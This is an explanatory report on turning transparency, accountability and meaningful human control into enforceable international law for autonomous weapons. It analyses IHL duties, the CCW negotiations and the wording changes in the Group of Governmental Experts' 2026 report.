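# Turning transparency, accountability and meaningful human control into enforceable law for autonomous weapons

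## What are autonomous weapons, and what makes a rule about them enforceable?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and campaigners call it a killer robot. Governments have debated such weapons in Geneva since 2013, in recent years through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). States, engineers and campaigners have come to agree on the broad principles that people should control the use of force, that they should understand the machines they use for it, and that somebody should answer for the result. Very little of this is yet law as a military lawyer would recognise it, with a named party, a duty and a consequence. The reasons are partly political, but the principles are also hard to write as rules, beginning with the question of which weapons they cover.

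### Which weapons count

An autonomous weapon selects a target and engages it by itself. These "critical functions" distinguish it from weapons that automate only other tasks, such as a cruise missile that navigates itself or a drone that can take off and land on its own. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for two Dutch government advisory bodies, traces the focus on these functions to a common intuition that machines may take over repetitive work such as data analysis, but people should still make decisions about life and death.

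*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that before launch, someone loads a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. After activation, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with that profile and attacks when they match. The surroundings, rather than a command from the user, therefore determine when force is used, and the people who configured and launched the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. For example, the crew of Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal that fits its profile and then dives on the source. The crew has decided what kind of radar to target, but nobody has chosen the specific radar it hits. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks,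 includes such weapons in its definition even though an operator sets the parameters of the target.

A remotely piloted drone is uncrewed but not autonomous. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, watches live video over a satellite link, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either, because a person still decides whether to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System searches satellite and drone imagery for objects of military interest and marks them on a map, and officers decide what to strike and which weapon to use. Boutin warns that the preoccupation with autonomous weapons tends to draw attention away from the legal questions this kind of software raises.

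A 2012 US Defense Department directive, which Boutin quotes, classifies the weapons between the clear cases by what the operator still does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon can select its own targets, but an operator can override it. The usual example of a human-supervised weapon is the Phalanx gun, which can shoot down incoming missiles automatically while a ship's crew watches.

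Recent fighting has made these categories harder to tell apart. By 2025 both sides in the war in Ukraine were flying small attack drones with onboard image recognition. A pilot picks the target over a video link, and the software steers the last stretch after jamming cuts the link. These drones are semi-autonomous at most. In June 2025, however, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets on its own. The report came from one side in the war and relied on recovered hardware, which can show what a drone is able to do but seldom whether a person or the software chose the target in a particular strike. The same problem makes autonomous attacks in 2025 and 2026 hard to count, since a drone may leave identical wreckage whether or not it had a pilot.

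On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a definition by consensus. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with lethal results, without a human operator intervening. The International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC (2026)). The lawyer Aurel Sari is less sure. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The GGE's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing in plainer words. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third node fire, and the combination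 can change from one attack to the next. The word "capable" broadens the definition further. Read literally, it would seem to include a drone with an autonomous mode that its pilot never switches on. States may want a broad definition, but they cannot apply a rule without knowing which weapons it covers.

### How international law binds a state

Three principles recur in the debate. Human control means that people direct a use of force closely enough to answer for it. Transparency means that users can foresee how a weapon will behave, and that they and later investigators can find out why it behaved as it did. Accountability means that a person or a state bears the consequences when the weapon causes unlawful harm. Boulanin and colleagues derive something close to all three from international humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law of war. They conclude that complying with IHL depends on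 people being able to foresee a weapon's effects, administer its operation, and trace what happened back to whoever was responsible. They add that IHL does not specify in general how much human involvement this takes.

International law has no legislature, so a rule binds a state mainly because the state has consented to it, most clearly by joining a treaty. The other major source is custom, a general practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. Custom also binds states that never signed a treaty, except those that persistently objected while it was forming.

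A declaration, code of conduct or set of guidelines may contain the same words as a treaty, but as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Concept of Legalization*, they differ in what other states can do about a breach. A state that breaks a treaty incurs legal responsibility, whether or not anyone can prove intent. An injured state can demand reparation, use any dispute procedure that both have accepted, and take proportionate measures of its own. The state in breach cannot excuse itself by saying that its interests have changed. Under a non-binding text, the injured state can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues concede that the effect of this difference on behaviour still needed study, but they take the care with which states word their agreements as a sign that governments believe the effect is real. Over the years, declarations can also shape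 what states do and expect of each other, and so grow into custom or a later treaty.

The treaty at the centre of the debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) explains that a framework convention holds the technical provisions and separate protocols limit particular weapons, so states can add protocols for new weapons as needed. States also consent to each protocol separately. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them and has met on autonomous weapons since 2017.

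The CCW now has 128 parties and works by consensus, so in practice a few determined governments can block a text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026, opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia kept the parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

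Campaigners have understandably made that choice the main issue, but a binding treaty can still contain sentences that nobody can apply.

### Five questions to ask of a rule

Abbott and colleagues treat "legalization" as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply it. The dimensions vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. The duty in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards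 nuclear disarmament is binding but vague, which leaves states wide discretion.

For a single sentence in a treaty, statute or procurement contract, these dimensions come down to five questions: whom the rule binds, what that party must or must not do, by what standard others can judge the conduct, how anyone can show a breach, and what follows from one. A rule is enforceable to the extent that it answers them. Obligation concerns who must comply and what they face if they do not. Precision defines the conduct and the standard. Delegation matters most for the last two questions, because somebody has to find the facts and impose the consequence.

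The test does not require a world police force. Abbott and colleagues deliberately drop the idea that law needs a coercive sovereign, because almost no international institution would qualify. The test also does not measure whether states obey the rule or how much the rule requires of them, so a trivial rule can pass.

Lawyers have long argued about how much a law should spell out. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a judge or other adjudicator applies it to what they did. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what is allowed and for adjudicators. People are more likely to conform to a law when they can easily find out what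 it means for them.

This matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because engineers have to set the target profile before launch. A standard whose meaning becomes clear only after an attack comes too late to guide them.

Still, vague standards have advantages. They cover conduct that nobody foresaw, which is useful when technology changes this fast. Europe's early competition law combined the two forms: it banned price-fixing by name and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, which courts and officials developed over time into a detailed body of law. Vagueness also makes agreement possible. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states often prefer softer arrangements, with less precision or weaker obligations, to the hardest law available. A standard can even be stricter than a rule. Abbott and colleagues give the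 example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour and would slow to 40 if told to "drive slowly", but would not change their speed for a limit of 55.

However, most of these benefits depend on somebody having the authority to say what the standard means. National legal systems have courts for that, but the CCW has no court of its own. Abbott and colleagues observe that in most of international affairs, the states that a vague norm is meant to govern also interpret it, and no legislature can overrule a self-serving reading.

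### The test applied to control and to lasers

This test gives very different results for the principle that humans must keep meaningful control over weapons and for the ban on blinding lasers in the CCW's Protocol IV. States adopted that ban in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon on a battlefield.

| Question | "Humans must keep meaningful control" | Protocol IV on blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
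| Whom does it bind? | "Humans", with no state, commander, operator or manufacturer named | Each state that has joined the protocol |
| What must they do? | Keep control, of an unspecified thing | Not use or transfer lasers designed to blind |
| By what standard? | "Meaningful" | Permanent, seriously disabling loss of sight, tied to a figure on an eye chart |
| How can anyone show a breach? | No method | Evidence of a weapon's design; no inspections |
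| What follows from one? | Nothing specified | Nothing specific; the general law of state responsibility |

Supporters of meaningful human control offer it as a principle and expect a treaty to specify the details, which would require states to settle disputes they have so far been able to avoid. Boutin notes disagreement over whether people must control the weapon as a whole, its critical functions or each individual attack. It is also unclear whether an operator who can veto an attack, or who approves targets the machine has proposed, has meaningful control. If a treaty only repeated the phrase, two governments could sign it, field quite different weapons and both report in good faith that they comply.

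The laser ban leaves less room for that. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind corrective lenses, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". According to Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the Red Cross committee's legal division, the Americans proposed "specifically designed" and meant it to cover a laser with blinding as one of its functions. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". On the French reading, a state could have escaped the ban by giving its laser a second purpose. The Red Cross delegate pressed for the text to state the broader American meaning, and the delegations agreed.

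Delegates also argued over the number. The protocol equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, which roughly means being unable to make out at 20 feet what most people see at 200. A specialist on laser injuries told them this was the wrong measure. Acuity scales record how blurred a person's vision is, which suits cataracts, but a laser destroys parts of the retina. Several delegations kept a figure anyway because they wanted some way to establish a violation, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The protocol therefore contains both a functional description of blindness and an imperfect number that people can check.

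The protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four refused, arguing that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Largely for lack of time, negotiators also dropped an Austrian article that would have required parties to consult each other about compliance problems. A party that suspected another of cheating would have to gather its own evidence and rely on the general law of state responsibility. The protocol entered into force in July 1998, and the United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties, fewer than the CCW itself has.

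Making the ban precise also narrowed it. The Red Cross had asked for a ban on blinding as a method of warfare with any device, but several governments would accept only a ban limited to lasers. For lasers with other uses, such as range-finding, the protocol requires "feasible precautions", including training, against blinding people. This standard applies to states rather than individual soldiers because Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would be charged with war crimes.

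It is hard to judge how much the wording itself restrained anyone. On 5 October 1995, the day of the final negotiating session, the US Army was ordered to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme. But the Pentagon had renounced lasers designed to blind five weeks earlier, after pressure from Congress and Human Rights Watch, and the protocol's central phrase came from that announcement. The episode is better evidence that states will accept a precise rule about a weapon they are already prepared to give up than that the rule's precision persuaded them to give it up.

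Lasers were also easier to regulate because the ban depends on an injury that doctors can examine and a purpose that engineers build into a device. Control is a relation between people and a machine, and it changes with the mission. A commander may have ample control of a weapon over an empty stretch of sea but very little control of the same weapon in a city. States have not agreed on even a rough measure of control comparable to an eye chart for vision.

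## What does the law of war already require of the people who use them?

International humanitarian law (IHL) regulates attacks but has no rule about controlling a weapon. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons. The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I* of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but its core rules on attacks also bind them as customary law. These rules are easiest to apply when a person picks a target and then attacks it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon launches it before knowing the specific target and may never learn what it was.

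### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 48 places it on the parties to the conflict at all times. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school has no military use. Soldiers who surrender or are helpless from their wounds are not lawful targets either.

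If a weapon finds its target hours after launch, the user has to classify the target before anyone has seen it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (December 2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concludes that advance classification works only for targets whose status will probably stay the same until the strike. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature and will usually remain one until then. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they use it, and a weapon that searches for lorries of that shape may hit one full of fleeing civilians.

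A person can gain or lose protection from attack faster than a lorry can. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It argues from examples rather than test results. Better sensors may weaken some of these examples, but others depend on intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not, and their movements may be identical.

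Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The ICRC likens using a weapon without being able to understand, predict and explain what it will do in the circumstances to firing blind. On this reading, the law already requires predictability, although it does not specify how much.

The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Those who plan or decide on an attack must make this assessment before launching it, and they are judged on what they could reasonably foresee. There is no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage. If the target is chosen later, both the expected harm and the expected advantage can change in the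 meantime. A radar that stood on an empty hill in the morning may be next to a clinic by noon, and destroying it may no longer matter if the air raid it threatened is over. The ICRC would require the user to assess every strike the weapon could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. That is possible only if the user sets tight limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

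Article 57 sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Attackers must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

Article 57 also provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The drafters did not specify who must cancel the attack or to whom the facts must become apparent. This hardly matters when a pilot is looking at the target, but if nobody is watching, the facts may not become apparent to anyone.

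During the negotiations, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase "those who plan or decide" could burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibilities, as Jensen (2020) recounts in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. Most delegations still wanted one provision to cover every rank. One speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) said the duty to take a precaution falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take it. For an autonomous weapon, that probably includes the commander who approves the mission, the officer who sets its limits and the person who launches the weapon.

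### A convoy enters the search area

Suppose a commander preparing an air raid launches a munition like the Harpy to search a rural area of ten by ten kilometres for an air-defence unit's mobile radars. The munition can circle for two hours and will dive on the first signal that fits its target profile. It has no data link. Recent surveillance shows no civilians near the radars. Forty minutes after launch, buses carrying displaced families take an unexpected detour into the area and stop beside a radar truck.

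The buses are in danger because they are close to something the munition will attack. The munition will not home in on the buses themselves, because they emit no radar signal.

| Duty | At launch | After the convoy arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is military | Met: an air-defence radar is military by nature | Still satisfied |
| Choose the weapon and method that minimise civilian harm | Met if no feasible alternative was safer | Too late to choose again |
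| Refrain from launching if the expected harm is excessive | Met on the information available | Nobody can repeat the comparison in time to affect the strike |
| Warn civilians if circumstances permit | Probably excused, because a warning would alert the radar crews | Possible only if somebody notices the convoy |
| Choose the least dangerous of several similar targets | The commander approved a type of radar and left the individual one open | The munition dives on the first match, even if another radar stands in an empty field |
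| Cancel or suspend if the harm becomes excessive | Had not yet arisen | Impossible without a data link |

The commander has probably broken no rule. That would change if the road were a known evacuation route, or if the crew had a recallable munition ready on the next launcher. It would also change if the target profile were the outline of a large vehicle instead of a radar signal, since the buses could then trigger the strike. On these facts, though, a lawful launch may lead to a strike that anyone watching the road would have had to call off.

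Older weapons can produce the same result. Jensen quotes two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that nobody has been able to call back a projectile since the first thrown rock. A gunner who fires just before a bus comes round the corner is in the same position as the commander. But a shell is in the air for a minute or two at most, while an advanced version of the Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, so a forecast made at its launch is less reliable.

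### The case that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law suffices, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. Gerald Mako sets out the Russian position in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russia accepts that the commander who assigns a mission is accountable for it, but believes each state should decide the "forms and methods" of control. The measures it considers suitable include limits on targets, area and time, and the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off. These overlap considerably with what the ICRC wants, but Russia objects to an international standard that would oblige it to adopt them.

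Russia also argues that well-designed autonomous weapons could improve compliance, because machines do not get tired or frightened. Mako responds by citing Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in the previous year. Some Russian operators deliberately hunted civilians with drones they fully controlled until impact through a fibre-optic cable. These attacks badly damage Russia's credibility on compliance, but they are much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people chose the victims. They also count against the view that human control protects civilians by itself.

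The American argument is that human control is only a means. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said in 2019 that it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". On this view, an attack should be judged by whether it respects distinction, proportionality and precautions, and if a machine helps with that, the law has no reason to prefer a human. Jensen reaches the same conclusion from the text of Article 57, which he reads as prescribing an analysis without reserving it for people. In his view, the standard should be the best application possible rather than the best "humanly possible".

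He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target in bad weather, cannot see it, and releases a bomb relying on a briefing and the aircraft's computer. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer, not the pilot, gathered the intelligence and did the legal analysis beforehand. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not judge the target personally. But someone in the targeting cell had examined that particular target, whereas nobody had done so in the convoy case.

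Other lawyers maintain that control exercised in advance is still human control. In a 2018 guest post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent ICRC policy, the writer points out that people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks, so the choice is between a person deciding live and a person defining the decision process earlier. The writer concedes that some attacks may still need extensive direct human involvement. When a reader asked how this could hold for a weapon that keeps learning, the writer replied that developers would have to restrict in advance what it could learn.

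The argument works better for some duties than for others. An engineer can specify in advance how to recognise a military radar, but knows nothing about the buses or how much destroying the radar will be worth to a commander on the day.

Human control can also lead to more deaths. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Crootof compares a precision-guided munition with a piloted bomber. The bomber gives a person more control, but the munition may be more accurate and puts no crew at risk. She would reject any definition of control that increased the danger to soldiers and civilians.

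### The case that it is not

The ICRC agrees with much of this. It maintains that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons and severely restricts others, and that a rigorous weapons review should lead a state to many of the limits the ICRC proposes. It wants a treaty partly because states read the existing rules differently, which leaves developers and commanders without clear instructions. It also wants to go further than existing law for ethical reasons. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting targets to military objectives by nature, so that the text under discussion in Geneva would not "merely restate" international humanitarian law.

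The landmine is the best historical evidence for adding specific rules on autonomous weapons to the general law of war. The ICRC regards it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off. The general rules on attacks already applied to mines, but states added special restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. In 1997 most states decided that restrictions had failed and banned anti-personnel mines, and the number of victims then fell sharply. The precedent is less encouraging for the major military powers, the states that matter most here, because the ICRC acknowledges that they have been reluctant to give up mines before their rivals do.

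Some lawyers take a stricter view of existing law than the ICRC does. A 2018 post for the European Society of International Law, *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required by International Law?*, argues that people must make the legal judgements "in real time" whenever they use force. On this view, engineers may not build a weapon able to make targeting decisions. The post cites the African Group of states, which told the GGE that human control was a legal standard and not a matter of goodwill. However, Article 57 does not mention real time, and the argument would make the Harpy unlawful after some thirty years in service.

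Other governments have looked for a middle course. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others that would base prohibitions and other measures on IHL. A state can believe the existing principles are sound and still write down what they mean for a particular weapon.

### Judgement, attacks and feasibility

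Most of these disagreements stem from three questions of interpretation. The most basic is whether IHL requires human judgement. Boulanin and colleagues contrast two views. On the first, IHL regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any mixture of people and machines that avoids unlawful results. On the second, IHL also requires people to evaluate and judge, so avoiding unlawful results is not enough. The wording of IHL gives some support to the second view, because only people can "plan or decide" in a sense that makes them answerable.

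But the ICRC and Jensen are closer on this than their conclusions suggest. The ICRC accepts a person's judgement at activation, without approval of each strike, provided that the judgement holds for every strike that may follow. Jensen keeps commanders responsible for the weapons they send out. They disagree about a weapon that would weigh civilian harm against military advantage after launch. Jensen would allow it if it did this well enough, but the ICRC would not, because it holds that people cannot delegate that determination to a machine.

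The meaning of "attack" is also unsettled. Article 49 defines an attack as any violent act against the enemy, offensive or defensive, but doesn't specify when it begins or ends. If a weapon can strike five times in one flight and the whole flight is one attack, the commander can weigh the total civilian harm against the total military advantage, and four of the strikes may make up for one that would be unlawful on its own. If each strike is an attack, each has to be lawful. The ICRC takes the second view but makes an allowance for strikes that form part of a concerted operation, so the commander in the convoy example may count what each destroyed radar contributes to the air raid.

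The ICRC also holds that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon, since that is the last moment a person can make the assessment. It cites the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If an attack began only when the munition locked on to a radar, the commander would make every check before the attack, and no person would make any judgement during it.

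The point at which the duty to cancel an attack ends is just as important for the people on the buses. Jensen writes that the duty lasts until launch, whereas the IIHL speaker thought that precautions sometimes continue during an attack. The ICRC expects attackers to keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. Yet Jensen, a defender of existing law, adds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using information from outside or from its own sensors, and that this is partly a design requirement. Taken literally, this surprisingly strict rule would exclude the munition in the example, which has no data link and cannot recognise a bus.

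The third dispute is over the word "feasible". The CCW's protocols define it as practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The commander could argue that cancelling was never feasible because the munition had no communications link. If that argument succeeded, an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons it cannot recall. The ICRC rejects the argument. It holds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed, and that the attacker may have to use the other weapon instead.

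That sensibly shifts attention to the choice of weapon, which a person makes and can be asked to justify. Uncertainty remains because the alternative must also be feasible. Jamming may make a data link useless, and a crewed aircraft puts its crew at risk. According to the ICRC's online casebook, relevant factors include the need to save certain weapons for targets that are more important or more dangerous to civilians, so a commander might lawfully hold back the recallable munitions. The duty can also grow with technology. An army will find it harder to argue that watching the road was impracticable as reliable links and cameras become cheap, though the Protocol does not set a date or price at which that argument fails.

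### Public conscience and custom

Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that a much older provision, the Martens clause, already prohibits them. The clause is named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference and appears in Article 1 of *Additional Protocol I*. In cases no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". These opponents argue that if the public finds it abhorrent for a machine to select people to kill, such weapons are unlawful even without a new treaty.

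The clause rebuts the claim that whatever no treaty forbids must be allowed, but it is much less useful as a prohibition. Russia includes it among the existing rules that make a treaty unnecessary. The Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, argues that its humanitarian purpose could favour autonomous weapons if they spared civilians. The clause does not specify how to measure public conscience or who should do so, so each side can cite it. The ICRC left it outside the scope of its 2025 legal analysis. The guest post on its blog suggests treating humanity and conscience as reasons for a separate rule on human involvement, which states would have to be persuaded to accept on its own merits.

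Crootof reports that some writers went further and claimed that meaningful human control is already customary law. They inferred this from the many statements of support and the lack of opposition, and thought the rule was either new or long-standing but only recently noticed. She replies that states agreed on the phrase but not on what it required. One state might require a person to approve every action, another might require only that a person be able to veto it, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control. In 2014 an American delegate implied something like the third position. A court asked to apply the supposed custom would therefore find no common conduct to enforce.

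The claim has weakened since Crootof wrote in 2016, because it relied on an absence of opposition and Russia now calls meaningful human control an inappropriate standard with no basis in existing law. Military practice offers somewhat better support. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator supervising. This practice is fairly consistent, but it counts as custom only if states think the law requires it. They may just as well be cautious because they do not yet trust the weapons, in which case the practice could end once they do. The ICRC uses the practice as an argument for agreeing on a treaty soon.

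## What have states agreed to write down?

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report by consensus, meaning that no state formally objected, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The report centres on "elements of an instrument" (the Geneva elements), numbered paragraphs that states could later put into a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. They do not bind anyone yet. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had instructed the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed governments to work on the same text whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

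Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, introduced a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. The GGE met formally for thirty days over three years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries in favour. The version of 18 December 2025 recorded a provisional consensus, on the understanding that no part was agreed until every state had agreed to the whole text. In den Bosch revised it again in June 2026 and circulated a draft report on 7 July. The GGE then made some of its most important cuts to the text in the last week.

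### Prohibited, must, should and needed

"Must" and "is prohibited" express duties, while "should" expresses a recommendation. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS used the stronger wording mostly for things the law already required. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and it prohibited attacking civilians with any autonomous weapon. IHL forbids both, whatever the weapon. The draft also prohibited weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It said that states "must" suppress violations, have internal procedures for investigating incidents, and ensure that individuals are held accountable for how they use these weapons. Most of this follows from existing treaties, although the draft was more explicit about investigations.

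One paragraph, which used "shall", went further than existing law. It would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except the few they needed for training and countermeasures. *Additional Protocol I* requires its parties to review new weapons but does not expressly forbid them to build an unlawful one.

On human control the language was weaker. The draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, without naming anyone who has to exercise it. States "should" ensure this control by several measures:

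- A person in a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations.
- Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, for instance by learning during the mission.
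- Users should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.
- States should confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

So the measures that an engineer could test were only recommendations. A state could have fielded a weapon with no off switch, against the recommendation, and still claimed to exercise whatever control the context called for. The draft added that everyone "must" take its prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in design, development and use, but a state could consider a measure and then reject it.

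The measures were also fairly modest and would not have made the people on the buses in the convoy example any safer. The commander had already limited the type of target, the area and the time. Nobody could recall the munition, but the draft accepted self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation, so a munition that destroyed itself after two hours would have been acceptable.

The drafters also used "should" for weapons reviews, although Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I* already makes them compulsory for its parties. They avoided weakening that duty by describing the recommendations as additional to states' legal obligations.

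### What the GGE cut in the last week

The dispute over verbs led to the removal of the text's clearest addition to existing law, a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that he had removed it, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risks of transferring these weapons and of their falling into other hands.

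The published report also dropped the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares the report with the June draft and describes the arguments behind the changes. Israel objected that IHL requires a reasonable effort before an attack to assess the expected harm using the information available. It argued that a weapon's lawful use does not depend on foreseeing its effects, since unexpected things happen constantly in war. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already said that autonomous weapons may be used only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

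Israel had a point that "anticipated" is an addition, since Article 51 of *Additional Protocol I* refers to effects that the attacker cannot limit. But it is hard to see how a commander could judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without being able to anticipate it. The American objection is weaker. If a general promise to obey IHL is enough, almost any detailed clause based on IHL is redundant, yet the United States had itself asked for detail. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the country wanted the GGE in 2025 to spell out the core requirements of IHL instead of adopting human control as a new standard. Opponents could reject a clause as superfluous if it repeated the law and as unacceptable if it went further, which put supporters of a detailed text in a difficult position.

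The deletion does not change Article 51 for the states it binds, but a government defending a strike could now cite the deletion as evidence that states considered a rule on predictability and failed to agree on one.

Other cuts were less conspicuous. The June draft required a state to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon operated. The GGE removed all four terms after Russia, India and Israel complained that some were unclear. It also removed the limit on the number of engagements and the recommendation to review existing weapons after significant modifications. In another paragraph, in den Bosch replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with one to ensure that they can understand it, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. Under the new wording, an army could comply by issuing a clear manual, even if its operators never read it.

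It is less clear whether the clause against a weapon changing its own mission parameters survived. The magazine 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions. But a few hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey was still explaining its reading of paragraph 36(d), which it said allowed autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorised. Either delegates cut the clause that evening, or a version survived that the magazine did not consider equivalent.

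The control clause was kept, but "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement", a change that 한겨레21 attributes to the United States and others. "Human" could describe both nouns in the old wording but describes only "judgement" in the new one, which leaves room to argue that a machine may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended linking "human" to both words.

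By the evening of 4 September, at least one clause had stronger wording, under which states "must" review weapons. Turkey put on record that "must", in that paragraph and several others, reflected only duties each state already had. Turkey has not joined *Additional Protocol I*, so on its reading the stronger wording does not give it any duty to review weapons under Article 36.

| Clause | December 2025 draft | Compared with existing law | Adopted report |
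|---|---|---|---|
| No inherently indiscriminate weapons | "is prohibited" | The same | General prohibitions remain |
| No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects | "is prohibited" | The same, according to the ICRC and Austria; Israel disagrees | Deleted |
| No making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | "shall refrain" | Goes further | Deleted |
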